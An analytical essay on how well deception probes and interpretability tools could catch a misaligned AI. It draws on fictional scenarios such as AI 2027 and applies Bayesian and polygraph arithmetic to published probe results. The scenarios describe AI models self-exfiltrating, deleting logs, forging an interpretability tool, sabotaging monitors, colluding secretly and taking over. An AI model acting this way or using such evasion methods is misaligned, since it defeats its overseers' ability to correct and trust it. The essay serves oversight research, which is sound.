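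DeepCent also has a copy of Agent-4 but still decides to freeze it. It worries about sabotage, and it loses little by doing without Agent-4 because Deep-1 is nearly as capable. The two countries lean towards opposite verdicts but take much the same action. Both have another model to use, which may explain their decisions just as well as the evidence does.

The American verdict on Agent-4 was correct, but both shutdowns came too late to contain it, because it already had copies in other countries. Agent-4 expected that OpenBrain might detect its misalignment, so it let Chinese hackers steal its weights, which is how DeepCent got its copy. It then deleted the evidence of its part in the theft from the logs, among other records. Before DeepCent froze it, Agent-4 copied its weights to crypto-mining farms and small cloud providers around the world. In November it published them, and over a dozen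 countries began using it. Agent-4 and DeepCent's model eventually bargained for three-quarters of space, leaving the last quarter to Elara-3 and the humans it served.

In a comment on the scenario, Kokotajlo admits that *AI 2027*'s slowdown ending is flawed because Agent-4 "just rolls over and dies" when people decide to shut it down. A footnote in *AI 2027* calls escape possible but not the most likely course, because someone would probably notice eventually and the AI would lose more than it gained. The footnote also lists reasons to doubt this: aligning a successor might be hard, a company in a race might respond to an escape with hasty and ineffective fixes, and copies outside the datacentre could act without waiting for human approval.

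This disagreement affects how useful early warnings are. If Agent-4 prefers to stay and scheme inside the company, researchers can take weeks to build a stronger case from a suspicious probe reading. If it is ready to leave once it expects to be caught, a slow investigation that it can observe gives it a reason and the time to escape.

### The warning signs go away

In the race ending of *AI 2027*, the evidence against Agent-4 is the same as in the slowdown ending, but the committee votes to keep using the model. OpenBrain says it is adding safety measures to make its AI both more capable and more trustworthy. In practice it makes some quick fixes, including a change to the Spec and a little retraining with a new technique. The warning signs go away, and the leaders are too easily convinced that they have dealt with the risk, but *AI 2027* states that "The problem was real and the fixes didn't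 work."

The leaders take the missing signs as evidence that the fixes worked, but the signs would probably be missing even if the fixes had failed. Retraining might make Agent-4 honest, or it might only change the behaviour and activations that had looked suspicious. Agent-4 also becomes more cautious after the vote to avoid proving its critics right. To tell these cases apart, OpenBrain would need a test that neither the retraining nor Agent-4's caution could have affected. *AI 2027* doesn't specify whether the new technique trained the model against the probes. NeuroMorph's safety team at least found out that much of the decline it saw in reward hacking wasn't real.

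OpenBrain's safety team keeps looking for ways to catch misalignment and test whether the fixes worked. According to a footnote, this is hard because events now move very fast and the team's adversary keeps getting better. The team's few human researchers face a collective that works at 60 times human speed. The team can use many copies of Agent-3 to write experiments quickly, but it can't trust Agent-3 to distinguish a good solution from one that only looks good, so human judgement is still the bottleneck.

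Some evidence still gets through. The weaker AIs can read most of Agent-4's research and understand some of it, and they flag some of its lies as suspicious. When people ask Agent-4 to explain, it says the work is too complicated for them, the same excuse it makes in the slowdown ending. This is true of some of the work, so the excuse is hard to dismiss, and here no outside experts come in to challenge it. The alignment team becomes more suspicious and writes more urgent memos, but the company ignores them as it did the earlier ones.

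Most of what Agent-4 does wrong at this stage isn't hidden. It is researching how to align Agent-5 to itself, which looks very similar to researching how to align Agent-5 to the Spec. A probe that flags thoughts about alignment or control would therefore flag the legitimate project too. To tell them apart, the probe would have to detect whose goals Agent-4 intends to give Agent-5, which is much harder than detecting the topic.

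Agent-4 uses obfuscation and perhaps hacking to hide what it must. Kokotajlo and colleagues think it could probably find security flaws in some of the servers it runs on and gain root access, meaning full control of those machines. It might then directly control what the human teams see. Even a probe that computes its score correctly is useless if the numbers it receives aren't the ones the model computed.

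### Agent-5's interpretability tool

Agent-4 comes to understand its own cognition and uses that understanding to build Agent-5 in November 2027. Agent-5 is somewhere between a neural network and an ordinary computer program, with many of its weights rewritten as readable code. In principle this should make it easier to inspect than Agent-4, but the code is very long and arcane, and people can read all of the code in the datacentre without understanding it.

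OpenBrain monitors Agent-5 with its three previous models, though Agent-2 and Agent-3 are obsolete and Agent-4 is colluding with Agent-5. Agent-2 does most of the monitoring because Agent-3 and Agent-4 are slower and cost more to run than Agent-5, and it is hard to justify paying more for a less intelligent monitor. Agent-5 designed much of the monitoring system itself and is trying to sabotage it. It could go further and show people faked code, but it considers the risk of detection too high.

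In *AI 2027*, Agent-5 has an excellent sense of what evidence would make the Oversight Committee slow down, and makes sure that none appears. It also supplies evidence that will earn it more trust. One example, given in a footnote, is a fake mechanistic interpretability tool that gives accurate results in every test case but "falsely declares the model's thoughts to be benign".

Early in the story, OpenBrain's alignment team wonders whether an earlier model, Agent-1, is committed to honesty or has only learned to be honest about things that people can check. Kokotajlo and colleagues write that a conclusive answer would require mechanistic interpretability. Agent-5's tool appears to give the committee this kind of evidence, but the evidence is forged.

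An interpretability tool can pass every test and still be wrong about the model that matters, because researchers can only test it on cases where they already know the answer. For instance, they might use a model organism with a planted fault, or tell a model to think about a certain subject and check whether the tool reports it. They can't test it on Agent-5's secret plans, because they don't know what those are. A tool that works properly except when it reads thoughts about those plans will therefore get a perfect score. AI 2027 doesn't explain how the tool recognises the exceptions, but Agent-5 is well placed to build one that does, since it knows which of its thoughts it has to hide.

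Running more tests of the same sort doesn't help. Suppose the researchers try the tool on 300 cases and it gets all of them right. If it were wrong in 1 percent of such cases, the chance of a perfect result would be

$$0.99^{300} \approx 0.05$$

so they could be fairly confident that the error rate is below about 1 percent. This holds for cases drawn from the same population as the tests. Agent-5's plans don't come from that population, and Agent-5 chose where the tool would fail. The 300 successes tell the researchers almost nothing about the reading that they care about most.

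An honestly made probe can have a milder version of this problem, since it may work on staged lies and miss real ones, but nobody has designed it to fail in the most dangerous case. OpenBrain's human safety team trained the probes for Agent-3, so the similar readings that raised suspicions about Agent-4 came from a method people had developed. By November, the committee is relying on a tool made by Agent-5, the model it is examining. People could check that tool against one Agent-5 had no part in making, if they could still build one that works on Agent-5.

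The committee has little interest in checking. It had already decided that things were probably fine, nothing bad has happened since, and China is only a few months behind. People who suspect a trick "sound like conspiracy theorists", because every test they could cite supports the tool. OpenBrain gives Agent-5 more autonomy and leaves the compromised monitoring system in place.

Meanwhile, Chinese safety researchers present a case for misalignment that frightens their General Secretary, and he offers unprecedented concessions for a treaty to pause development. He also wants one because DeepCent is now three months behind and he fears that advanced AI could let the United States overthrow his government. As in the earlier vote, the side that would lose most from a pause is the least persuaded by the evidence. OpenBrain's leaders ask the President why they should stop when they are winning,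 and he agrees.

### Models whose thoughts nobody reads

*How AI Takeover Might Happen in 2 years* (Clymer, 2025) describes a fictional company that uses loops of self-improvement to train a powerful model called U3. As U3 rapidly automates the company's research, people begin to worry about its alignment and its thought processes, which they can't understand. They largely set these worries aside because of intense commercial and geopolitical competition. U3 develops misaligned goals while appearing cooperative, becomes superintelligent and secretly takes control of its creators' infrastructure.

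If the only complaint about U3 is that nobody can read its thoughts, there is no particular finding for anyone to explain. OpenBrain's researchers, by contrast, can ask their opponents to explain why Agent-4 thinks about deception while it speeds up code. In U3's case, people who want to continue can point out that they have seen no evidence of a plot, and people who want to stop can answer that they wouldn't expect to see any even if there were one. Both may be right, so the outcome depends on which side has to prove its case, and in a race that will usually be the side that wants to stop.

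A probe can work on a model whose thoughts people can't read, because its makers don't need to translate those thoughts into English. The fictional probes in AI 2027 raise alarms about a model that thinks in neuralese. But the makers do need good examples, and the company needs to care enough to collect them and follow up the alarms. Clymer says the worries come to nothing because of competition, which a better probe wouldn't remove.

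If nobody had caught Agent-4 in AI 2027, there would have been no memo to leak and probably no vote on whether to stop.

Deep-1 is a similar case in the AI Futures Project's scenario. It is misaligned, but it handles DeepCent's security, writes its training code and decides which experiments to run. People monitor its behaviour, but it evades the monitoring to talk to Agent-4 in secret. Chinese experts ask Deep-1 to help them judge whether Agent-4 is aligned, but no government orders an evaluation of Deep-1 like the one that Agent-4 and Elara-3 undergo. Deep-1, later called Deep-2, ends up with half of space, twice as much as Agent-4, because it has more compute and the trust of the Chinese government. It might have lost both if someone had found good evidence that it was misaligned.

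### The scenarios compared

In these stories, a reading of a model's activations never proves by itself that the model is misaligned. Even in the slowdown ending, OpenBrain gets its proof by collecting Agent-4's lies and comparing the answers of isolated versions. The readings matter mainly because they can persuade people to investigate or stop. The table separates what people learn about the model from what they do about it, with a row for each point where somebody has to interpret the evidence.

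| Scenario | What people read | What it shows | Who believes it | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *AI 2027*, slowdown ending | Probe readings and noise tests, then Agent-4's messages and its answers under questioning | Grounds for suspicion before the vote, proof after it | A narrow majority of the committee acts on the suspicion, and OpenBrain's leaders accept the proof | OpenBrain shuts down Agent-4 and builds a more transparent model |
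| *AI 2027*, race ending, after the quick fixes | The earlier warning signs, which have now gone away | Apparent success, although Agent-4 is still misaligned | OpenBrain's leaders, but not the worried members of the safety team | Agent-4 stays in use and builds Agent-5 |
| *AI 2027*, race ending, with Agent-5 | Agent-5's thoughts, through a tool that Agent-5 made | Benign thoughts, which is false | The Oversight Committee | Agent-5 gets more autonomy |
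| AI Futures Project, NeuroMorph | Logs and reasoning traces after the hospital deaths, then deception probes | Neuro-2 knew of the risk; retraining seems to have worked on Neuro-3 | NeuroMorph, with doubts about Neuro-3 | The company uses Neuro-3 internally |
| AI Futures Project, United States | Edited logs, neuralese memories and live tests by Elara-3 | Ambiguous results, with Agent-4 more likely than not misaligned | The White House | The President has Agent-4 shut down after its weights have already left the country |
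| AI Futures Project, China | The published American results, with advice from Deep-1 | Ambiguous results | Most experts are uncertain and lean towards trusting Agent-4 | DeepCent freezes Agent-4 but keeps using Deep-1 |
| Clymer | Little, because U3's thoughts are inscrutable | No clear answer about U3's goals | Some people worry, but competition prevails | U3 takes covert control of its creators' infrastructure |

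## How accurate a detector each scenario needs

By Bayes' rule, the probability people should assign to misalignment after a probe reading depends on the probability they assigned beforehand, how often a misaligned model would produce that reading, and how often an aligned model would.

### What one flag is worth

The rule is simplest in terms of odds, the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it isn't. A probability of 20 percent corresponds to odds of 0.2/0.8, or 0.25. In this form, Bayes' rule is

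$$\text{posterior odds} = \text{prior odds} \times \text{likelihood ratio}$$

The prior odds express a belief before the evidence arrives, and the posterior odds express the updated belief. The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is if the model is misaligned than if it is not.

Suppose researchers give a model a 20 percent chance of being adversarially misaligned. They ask it one question that a misaligned model would answer with a lie and an aligned model would answer honestly, and they run a probe on the answer. The probe has a recall of 95 percent and a false positive rate of 1 percent. These inputs are illustrative, like all the probabilities below that describe a model. If the probe flags the answer, the likelihood ratio is 0.95/0.01 = 95, and the posterior odds are

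$$0.25 \times 95 = 23.75, \qquad \frac{23.75}{1 + 23.75} \approx 0.96$$

So one flag raises the probability of misalignment from 20 to about 96 percent. If the probe catches the same share of liars but has a false positive rate of 20 percent, the likelihood ratio falls to 4.75 and a flag raises the probability only to about 54 percent.

To reach 90 percent (odds of 9), the researchers need a likelihood ratio of 9/0.25 = 36. At 95 percent recall, this requires a false positive rate of at most 2.6 percent.

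Recall has little effect on how strongly a flag indicates misalignment. A probe that catches only half of the lies, with a false positive rate of 1 percent, still has a likelihood ratio of 50, so a flag from it raises the probability of misalignment from 20 to 93 percent. Low recall matters more when the probe doesn't flag an answer. The probability then falls from 20 to about 1 percent if the probe has 95 percent recall, but only to 11 percent if it has 50 percent recall.

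### Ten spies among 10,000 employees

Security agencies have the same problem when they screen staff with a polygraph, which records heart rate and other bodily responses during questioning. The US National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003) gives a hypothetical example of 10,000 employees, ten of whom are spies. It assumes an accuracy index (the same measure as AUROC) of 0.90. The likelihood ratios and percentages in the table follow from the report's counts.

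| Threshold | Spies who fail | Loyal employees who fail | Likelihood ratio of failing | Chance that someone who fails is a spy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Set to catch most spies | 8 of 10 | 1,598 of 9,990 | 5 | 0.5 percent |
| Set to limit false alarms | 2 of 10 | 39 of 9,990 | 51 | 4.9 percent |

A likelihood ratio of 51 would raise a 20 percent suspicion to 93 percent. Here only one employee in a thousand is a spy, so the same ratio leaves a 95 percent chance that an employee who failed is loyal. The National Research Council considered even this level of accuracy too optimistic. The median accuracy index in its laboratory data was 0.86, and it expected real screening to do worse.

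The chance that someone who fails a test is guilty depends far more on the base rate, the share of guilty people among those tested, than on the test's accuracy or threshold. The National Research Council illustrates this with a weaker test, which has an accuracy index of 0.80 and a recall of 50 percent. If investigators already think a criminal suspect has a 50 percent chance of being guilty, a failed test raises that to 81 percent. If one employee in a thousand is guilty, an employee who fails has a 0.4 percent chance of being guilty.

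An AI company may use probes both to investigate a particular model and to monitor its everyday responses. In the investigation, its researchers are like detectives with a suspect, and their prior that the model is misaligned may well be several percent or more. In everyday monitoring, they are like the agency that screens its whole staff. Dishonest responses are rare, because even a misaligned model does mostly honest work. A probe that is very informative about the answer to one well-chosen question can therefore be nearly useless on a response picked at random.

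Suppose a misaligned model lies in 1 percent of its responses. The probe with 95 percent recall and a 1 percent false positive rate would then flag 1.94 percent of its responses and 1 percent of an aligned model's. A flag on a random response therefore has a likelihood ratio of 1.94, not 95, and raises the researchers' probability that the model is misaligned from 20 to only 33 percent.

The prior is hard to defend because nobody has a record of past superhuman models from which to count the misaligned ones. For spies, the Council could at least set rough bounds. It counted one major spy caught among perhaps 100,000 agents in the FBI's history, and it thought the true base rate in security agencies was almost certainly far below 1 percent. Reasonable people can start from very different priors for misalignment, so the table gives the probability of misalignment after a flag for three of them.

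| Prior | Likelihood ratio 4.75 | Likelihood ratio 36 | Likelihood ratio 95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 percent | 9 percent | 42 percent | 66 percent |
| 20 percent | 54 percent | 90 percent | 96 percent |
| 50 percent | 83 percent | 97 percent | 99 percent |

Two members of an oversight committee could accept the same error rates for a probe and still disagree about whether a model it flags is misaligned, because they started with different estimates. With a likelihood ratio of 4.75, a member who started at a 2 percent chance of misalignment should still think the model is probably fine, while one who started at 50 percent should be seriously alarmed. A better probe narrows the gap, but even a ratio of 95 leaves them at 66 and 99 percent.

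Passing a test can also mislead people. At the stricter polygraph threshold, 8 of the 10 spies pass, so passing has a likelihood ratio of 0.8 and would lower the probability that someone is a spy only from 20 percent to 17 percent. Yet the Council found a widespread belief in several federal agencies that someone who passes is "cleared" of suspicion. It estimated that Robert Hanssen, an FBI agent who spied for years, could have taken three such tests in 15 years and probably would not have been caught before he did considerable damage. The Council was especially worried that officials who trust a polygraph too much will relax their other precautions.

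### 3,000 false alarms an hour

In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain runs 300,000 copies of Agent-4. Suppose that all of them are honest and that a probe with a 1 percent false positive rate checks each copy once an hour:

$$300{,}000 \times 0.01 = 3{,}000 \text{ false alarms an hour}$$

That is 72,000 false alarms a day. If the roughly ten experienced alignment researchers in OpenBrain's inner group split them over an eight-hour day, each would have to judge one alarm every four seconds. Hourly checks are also infrequent, because the copies think about 50 times as fast as people. Checking each copy once for every hour of thinking at human speed would produce 150,000 false alarms an hour.

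The researchers could raise the threshold. If they can properly investigate 200 alarms a day, they need a false positive rate of about 1 in 36,000. To be reasonably sure that the probe achieves this rate, they would have to test it on over 100,000 honest responses without a single false alarm. Raising the threshold would also make the probe miss more dishonest responses. The *AgentDecept* probe lost two-thirds of its recall when the limit on false alarms tightened from 2 to 1 percent, and 1 in 36,000 is several hundred times stricter than 1 percent.

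They also cannot treat the model as suspect just because the probe has flagged it at least once. With a 1 percent false positive rate and independent errors, an honest model has a 63 percent chance of setting off at least one alarm in 100 checks and a 99 percent chance in 500. In an hour with 300,000 checks, at least one alarm is practically certain whether or not the model is misaligned, so the likelihood ratio of "at least one flag" is about 1.

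The total number of alarms is more informative. If Agent-4 lies in 1 percent of the checks, the probe will raise about 5,820 alarms an hour, compared with 3,000 for an honest model. Chance would typically move the honest model's total by only about 55, so researchers who knew the false positive rate would almost certainly notice the difference. But an honest model would also produce 5,820 alarms if the probe's false positive rate on this kind of work were 1.94 percent instead of 1 percent. Running more checks reduces random error but doesn't resolve this uncertainty about the rate, and OpenBrain has no trusted model at Agent-4's level on which to measure it. If Agent-4 lies in only 0.01 percent of checks, it adds about 28 alarms an hour, which would take many hours to notice even if the rate were known perfectly.

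Doctors deal with a similar problem by testing in stages. They use a cheap test to pick out many people, most of them healthy, and then give only those people a more accurate but more expensive test. A follow-up check that wrongly flagged 1 percent of harmless cases would reduce OpenBrain's false alarms from 3,000 to 30 an hour, if its mistakes were unrelated to the probe's. The National Research Council recommended that agencies, if they use the polygraph at all, treat a failed test only as a trigger for further investigation. But it knew of no more accurate test for the second stage, and it found no serious studies of combined screening.

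Agent-3 is the obvious choice to review alarms about Agent-4, since it can work through thousands of cases. It could check whether a flagged copy's task called for thinking about deception, but it couldn't reliably judge what the copy was thinking, because by September 2027 Agent-4's neuralese has become as alien to Agent-3 as Agent-3's is to humans.

### When two signals are worth less than two

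Researchers who can't build a detector with a likelihood ratio of 36 might combine two weaker ones. If the detectors are independent, their ratios multiply, so two with a ratio of 6 each also give 36, and alarms from both raise the probability of misalignment from 20 to 90 percent. Independence here means that a false alarm from one detector on an aligned model doesn't make a false alarm from the other more likely, and that the same holds for correct alarms on misaligned models.

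Suppose two detectors each flag 60 of 100 misaligned models and 10 of 100 aligned ones, so each has a likelihood ratio of 6. If the detectors are independent, both flag 36 of the misaligned models and one aligned model, for a combined ratio of 36. With a 20 percent prior, that raises the probability of misalignment to 90 percent. But if the detectors share a weakness, such as reacting to any unusual style of reasoning, half of the aligned models that set off one might also set off the other. Both would then flag five aligned models, and the combined ratio would fall to 36/5 = 7.2. The second detector would multiply the ratio by 1.2 instead of 6, and the probability of misalignment would reach only 64 percent.

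Researchers would have to run both detectors on the same honest models and count how often both wrongly flag the same model. Testing each detector alone wouldn't show whether their errors overlap, because each one's error rates are the same either way.

Ten flags from copies of one model doing similar work are much weaker evidence than ten independent flags. The copies have the same weights and the same probe reads all of them, so a mistake about one copy is likely to recur in the others, just as a nervous person may fail repeated polygraph tests while telling the truth. Multiplying the flags' likelihood ratios would therefore overstate the evidence. With a ratio of 95 for each flag, the combined ratio would be about $6 \times 10^{19}$, which is correct only if the flags are independent.

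A simple bound shows how much this matters. Let $q$ be the probability that the probe systematically misreads an honest model on this kind of work and flags it every time. An honest model then produces any number of flags with a probability of at least $q$, and a misaligned model produces them with a probability of at most 1, so

$$\text{likelihood ratio of } n \text{ flags} \le \frac{1}{q}$$

If $q$ is 5 percent, the ratio can't exceed 20, so researchers who start at 20 percent can't get beyond 83 percent with this probe, however many flags it raises. To reach 90 percent, they must first be confident that $q$ is below about 2.8 percent, and more flags of the same sort can't give them that confidence.

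Flags from many copies still have some value. Combining them averages out random errors, and if they come from very different tasks, a quirk of one task is less likely to be responsible. The Council describes a comparable effect among polygraph examiners. When several examiners score a chart separately, averaging their scores partly cancels their individual errors. Examiners who see earlier scores first agree more, but their agreement adds little evidence, and the final verdict is probably less accurate.

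### The accuracy each story implies

The table translates each story into likelihood ratios. It uses a 20 percent prior throughout, except where the evidence builds on earlier suspicion.

| Scenario | Likelihood ratio that fits the story | Probability of misalignment afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| *AI 2027*, before the vote | About 3 from each of two independent signals | 69 percent |
| *AI 2027*, slowdown ending, after the investigation | A further 44 | 99 percent |
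| *AI 2027*, race ending, after the quick fixes | About 1 from the missing warning signs | Still about 68 percent |
| AI Futures Project, United States | Slightly more than 4 | Just over 50 percent |
| Clymer | 1, or any ratio if nobody acts on the reading | 20 percent |
| *AI 2027*, race ending, Agent-5's tool | Close to 1 | About 20 percent |

Catching Agent-4 doesn't require an accurate probe, because OpenBrain's researchers combine the probe's readings with the noise result. If they start with a 20 percent probability of misalignment, a signal with a likelihood ratio below 4 leaves misalignment less likely than not. Two equally strong signals therefore fit the scenario if each has a ratio between 2 and 4, since neither is then enough alone but together they make misalignment more likely than not. With a ratio of 3, the first signal raises the probability to 43 percent and the second raises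 it to 69 percent. A probe that flags 60 percent of misaligned models and 20 percent of aligned ones has a ratio of 3, so it would be good enough.

The argument depends on the two signals being independent, but they may share an innocent cause. Perhaps Agent-4 approaches alignment research in a strange way. Noise improves its results on alignment tasks, and alignment research is also the work most likely to put thoughts about deception in its activations. If half of the honest models that produced one anomaly also produced the other, the combined ratio would fall from 9 to 3.6 and the probability to 47 percent. The flags during unrelated work are therefore especially valuable, because an odd approach to alignment research wouldn't explain them.

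Raising the probability from 69 to 99 percent takes further evidence with a likelihood ratio of 44. In the slowdown ending, this evidence comes from contradictions between isolated versions of Agent-4 and from the new lie detector. OpenBrain's older lie detectors could hardly have supplied it because they raised many false alarms. If they caught 95 percent of lies and flagged 60 percent of honest statements, a flag would have a likelihood ratio of 1.6 and would raise a probability of 20 percent only to 28 percent.

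Suppose that in the race ending, the warning signs would disappear 95 percent of the time if the quick fixes had made Agent-4 aligned, and 90 percent of the time if Agent-4 had only become better at hiding. The likelihood ratio is 0.90/0.95, or about 0.95, so a 69 percent suspicion that Agent-4 is misaligned should fall only to 68 percent.

The American government in the AI Futures Project scenario needs a probability of misalignment just above 50 percent. From a prior of 20 percent, this takes a likelihood ratio just above 4, roughly what the polygraph provides at its looser threshold in the Council's example. If the leaked memo had already raised officials' estimate to 40 percent, a ratio just above 1.5 would be enough.

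Even so modest a ratio can be hard to obtain when the main witness is another AI. Suppose that a trustworthy Elara-3 would call Agent-4 misaligned 90 percent of the time if it was misaligned and 5 percent of the time if it wasn't. Its accusation would have a ratio of 18 and would raise the probability from 20 to 82 percent. Now suppose there is a 20 percent chance that Elara-3 is itself misaligned and would accuse its rival either way. The ratio becomes

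$$\frac{0.8 \times 0.90 + 0.2}{0.8 \times 0.05 + 0.2} = \frac{0.92}{0.24} \approx 3.8$$

and the probability reaches only 49 percent. A one-in-five doubt about Elara-3 therefore removes most of the value of its accusation. Clean logs are weak evidence too, because a misaligned Agent-4 that can edit them is about as likely to have them as an aligned one.

Chinese experts could reach the opposite conclusion from the same published results, without an arithmetic error, if they started with a different estimate of the probability of misalignment. With a likelihood ratio of 5, an initial estimate of 20 percent rises to 56 percent, while one of 10 percent rises to only 36 percent. In the story, Deep-1 also encourages them to doubt the tests, which lowers the ratio they would apply.

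Clymer's scenario doesn't require a detector to have any minimum accuracy. The people around U3 know that they can't understand its thoughts, but they would know this whether or not U3 was aligned. The likelihood ratio is therefore 1, and a prior of 20 percent stays at 20 percent. The story would also continue in the same way if a company had an excellent probe but never looked at its output, because the probe wouldn't affect anyone's beliefs.

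### Perfect accuracy on the wrong tests

All these calculations assume that a detector's error rates in tests also hold for the model in question. The Council doubted this for the polygraph. It based its estimate of accuracy on 57 studies of specific incidents, typically mock crimes with no serious consequences for anyone caught lying. It refused to generalise from them to security screening, where the examiner doesn't know what the person might be hiding. It also warned that spies have the strongest motive to learn countermeasures, which people in the studies mostly hadn't been trained to use. A test could therefore be least accurate for the people it matters most to catch.

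Agent-5's fake interpretability tool is the extreme case. Suppose a genuine tool would correctly identify every misaligned model, while a forged one would do the same in every test but always report that Agent-5's thoughts are benign. Both would pass every test with probability 1, so the likelihood ratio between forged and genuine is 1/1 = 1, and the successful tests don't change the committee's estimate of the probability that the tool is forged.

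That estimate determines how much a benign reading should lower the probability of misalignment. Let $g$ be the probability that the tool is forged if Agent-5 is misaligned. A misaligned Agent-5 gets a benign reading with probability $g$, and an aligned one always gets it, so the reading's likelihood ratio is $g$. If forgery is impossible, $g$ is 0 and a benign reading proves that Agent-5 is aligned. If $g$ is 0.5, the reading lowers the probability from 20 to 11 percent. If $g$ is 1, the probability stays at 20 percent.

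$g$ should be close to 1, because Agent-5 built the tool and, if misaligned, would have every reason to forge it. The committee would have to put $g$ at about 0.2 for a benign reading to lower the probability from 20 to 5 percent. It could justify that figure only by knowing how the tool was made and who could have interfered with it.

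## How well current probes detect deceptive responses

In published tests, some deception probes have AUROCs above 0.95, while others fall below 0.5, worse than a random ranking. Much of the gap comes from test design, particularly how closely the test data resembles the probe's training data and which honest responses researchers use for comparison.

### 95 to 99 percent recall, measured against ordinary chat

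Much of the later work builds on Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues (2025), who tested probes on Meta's Llama-3.3-70B in *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes*. They trained the probes on two simple datasets, one with the paired instructions described earlier and one with short role-playing scenarios. They then tested them on more realistic deception, with the model concealing insider trading in one test and deliberately doing badly on a safety evaluation in another. The AUROCs were between 0.96 and 0.999. At a threshold that flagged 1 percent of ordinary chat, the probe detected 95 to 99 percent of the deceptive responses.

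That 1 percent is based on chat that had nothing to do with deception. Such chat is a reasonable comparison for a monitor of a chatbot's everyday conversations, but it doesn't show how often the probe would flag an honest trader.

As a made-up example, suppose a probe scores ordinary chat at about 0.1, honest trading reports at 0.5 and dishonest ones at 0.9. A threshold of 0.2 would flag almost no chat and catch every dishonest report, but it would also flag every honest report. The probe would be useless for monitoring traders until someone raised the threshold. Yet its AUROC for trading reports would be a perfect 1, because every dishonest report scores above every honest one.

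Natarajan and colleagues cite follow-up work in which probes of this kind often flagged harmless fiction writing and role-play as deceptive.

Another favourable result comes from *Among Us* (2025), in which Golechha and Garriga-Alonso had language models play a game of the same name that involves lying to other players. They trained probes on instructions to pretend to be a dishonest model. The AUROCs were consistently above 0.95 on data unlike the training set, even when the probes were applied only to the deceptive statement and not to the reasoning before it. This training may have worked so well partly because a player whose role requires lying has, in effect, been instructed to lie.

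Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues cautioned that the deceptive actions in their tests were generally obvious to anyone who read the complete transcript, and they considered the probes insufficient as a robust defence.

### Different kinds of lies

Natarajan and colleagues used the same default instructions to train a probe on Gemma 2 9B, a much smaller model. Its mean AUROC across ten datasets was only 0.689. They then wrote 23 new pairs of instructions. Sixteen described particular kinds of deception, such as bluffing, concealment or lying under pressure, and seven were controls that described non-deceptive behaviour. The table compares the default probe with the best of those trained on the new pairs, on five of the datasets.

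| What the model does | Default probe | Best matched probe |
|---|---|---|
| Lies because the prompt tells it to | 0.984 | 0.985 |
| Writes disinformation | 0.842 | 0.901 |
| Doubles down on a lie about a known fact | 0.565 | 0.727 |
| Deliberately underperforms | 0.518 | 0.657 |
| Contradicts a known fact under pressure | 0.374 | 0.697 |

The default probe detects lies very well when the model is prompted to lie, and these lies are also the most similar to the probe's training data. When the model lies under pressure, the probe usually scores the honest answer as more deceptive than the lie.

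The best matched probes averaged 0.797 over all ten datasets. This figure is somewhat optimistic because Natarajan and colleagues ran every probe on each dataset and reported the best one, so some may have scored best by chance. When they chose a single probe in advance, using a small separate sample, the mean was 0.721. In further experiments on synthetic data, probes matched to a known type of deception often beat the default one, so some of the improvement is probably real.

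Natarajan and colleagues recommend that developers decide which kinds of deception worry them most and train probes for those. This is sensible advice for a company that wants to catch agents lying about test results. It is harder to apply to a model like Agent-4 in *AI 2027*, because OpenBrain doesn't know what Agent-4 is hiding or how.

The low scores don't mean that Gemma's activations lack the necessary information. When Natarajan and colleagues trained a separate probe on 80 percent of each dataset and tested it on the rest, the AUROC was at least 0.993 on nine of the ten datasets. Such a probe can exploit any quirk that distinguishes the two classes in its dataset, so these scores are an upper limit on what a linear probe can do there rather than a realistic forecast.

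Model size may also matter. In the 2025 work, a probe trained on the same instructions scored above 0.96 on deliberate underperformance by Llama-3.3-70B, which has almost eight times as many parameters as Gemma. Gemma's probe scored 0.518, though the comparison isn't exact because each model generated its own responses. Hollinsworth and colleagues found that every type of probe did far worse on the smallest model in each family they tested. Larger models may represent the difference between honest and deceptive answers more clearly.

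### Lies in pirate speech

In *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, Sachin Kumar tested probes on four sizes of Google's Gemma 3, from 1 billion to 27 billion parameters. The model answers each of the main dataset's 1,000 factual questions twice, once when told to be honest and once when told to give a false answer. On held-out questions, the probes' AUROC was at least 0.998 at every size.

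Kumar then had the models answer in eight styles, including pirate speech, slang and formal academic prose, with 200 honest and 200 deceptive responses in each. The probes did much worse, and those on the 27-billion-parameter model fell to chance. Larger models were generally more vulnerable. A monitor with this weakness could fail because a user asks for a poem, even if the model isn't trying to evade it.

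More varied training data fixed most of the problem. Kumar trained new probes on the original data plus pirate, formal, robotic and poetic responses, then tested them on the four styles left out of training (Shakespearean, childlike, slang and sarcastic). The mean AUROC was 0.979 for the 4-billion-parameter model and 0.983 for the largest. The activations therefore still contained the deception signal, but the original probes had learned it in combination with the style of their training examples.

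It is less clear what this signal represents. In 29 to 41 percent of the supposedly deceptive examples, the model gave the correct answer despite the instruction to lie. A probe that detected false statements should have scored these examples lower, but their AUROC was almost the same as for the successful lies (0.998 and 1.000 on the largest model). So the probe was responding to the instruction, or to an intention the instruction had produced, whether or not the model lied. Kumar points out that his data can't show whether the results would carry over to deception the model chooses for itself. Nobody tells Agent-4 to lie, so a probe that detects only the instruction would miss its lies.

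### From one dataset to another

Kumar also trained probes on role-playing scenarios and on examples from MASK, a benchmark that gives models a reason to contradict what they believe. The table shows the AUROCs on the largest model for probes trained on one dataset and tested on another.

| Training data | Tested on factual questions | Tested on role-play | Tested on MASK |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factual questions | 1.00 | 0.46 | 0.15 |
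| Role-play | 0.77 | 1.00 | 0.22 |
| MASK | 0.40 | 0.50 | 1.00 |

Each probe is nearly perfect on its own dataset, and most are at or below chance on other datasets. The AUROC of 0.15 means that the probe ranks the honest response as more deceptive in about 85 percent of pairs. Reversing its scores would give an AUROC of about 0.85, but a developer would need labelled examples of the new kind of lie to know to reverse them.

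On the 4-billion-parameter model, the role-play probe scored much higher, at 0.87 on factual questions and 0.85 on MASK. Kumar checked whether the failures on the two largest models came from reading the wrong layer, since the best layer differs between datasets. Using the best layer for the target dataset didn't help.

He concludes that deception isn't a single direction in the activations. One of his arguments for this is weak. When he limited a probe to the first principal component, the direction along which the activations vary most, its AUROC was only 0.61 to 0.80. But that direction needn't be the one that separates lies from honest answers, and the ordinary linear probe that scored 0.998 also uses just one direction. The probes' failures to transfer between datasets are better evidence, because they suggest that no single direction learned from one of these datasets works for the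 others.

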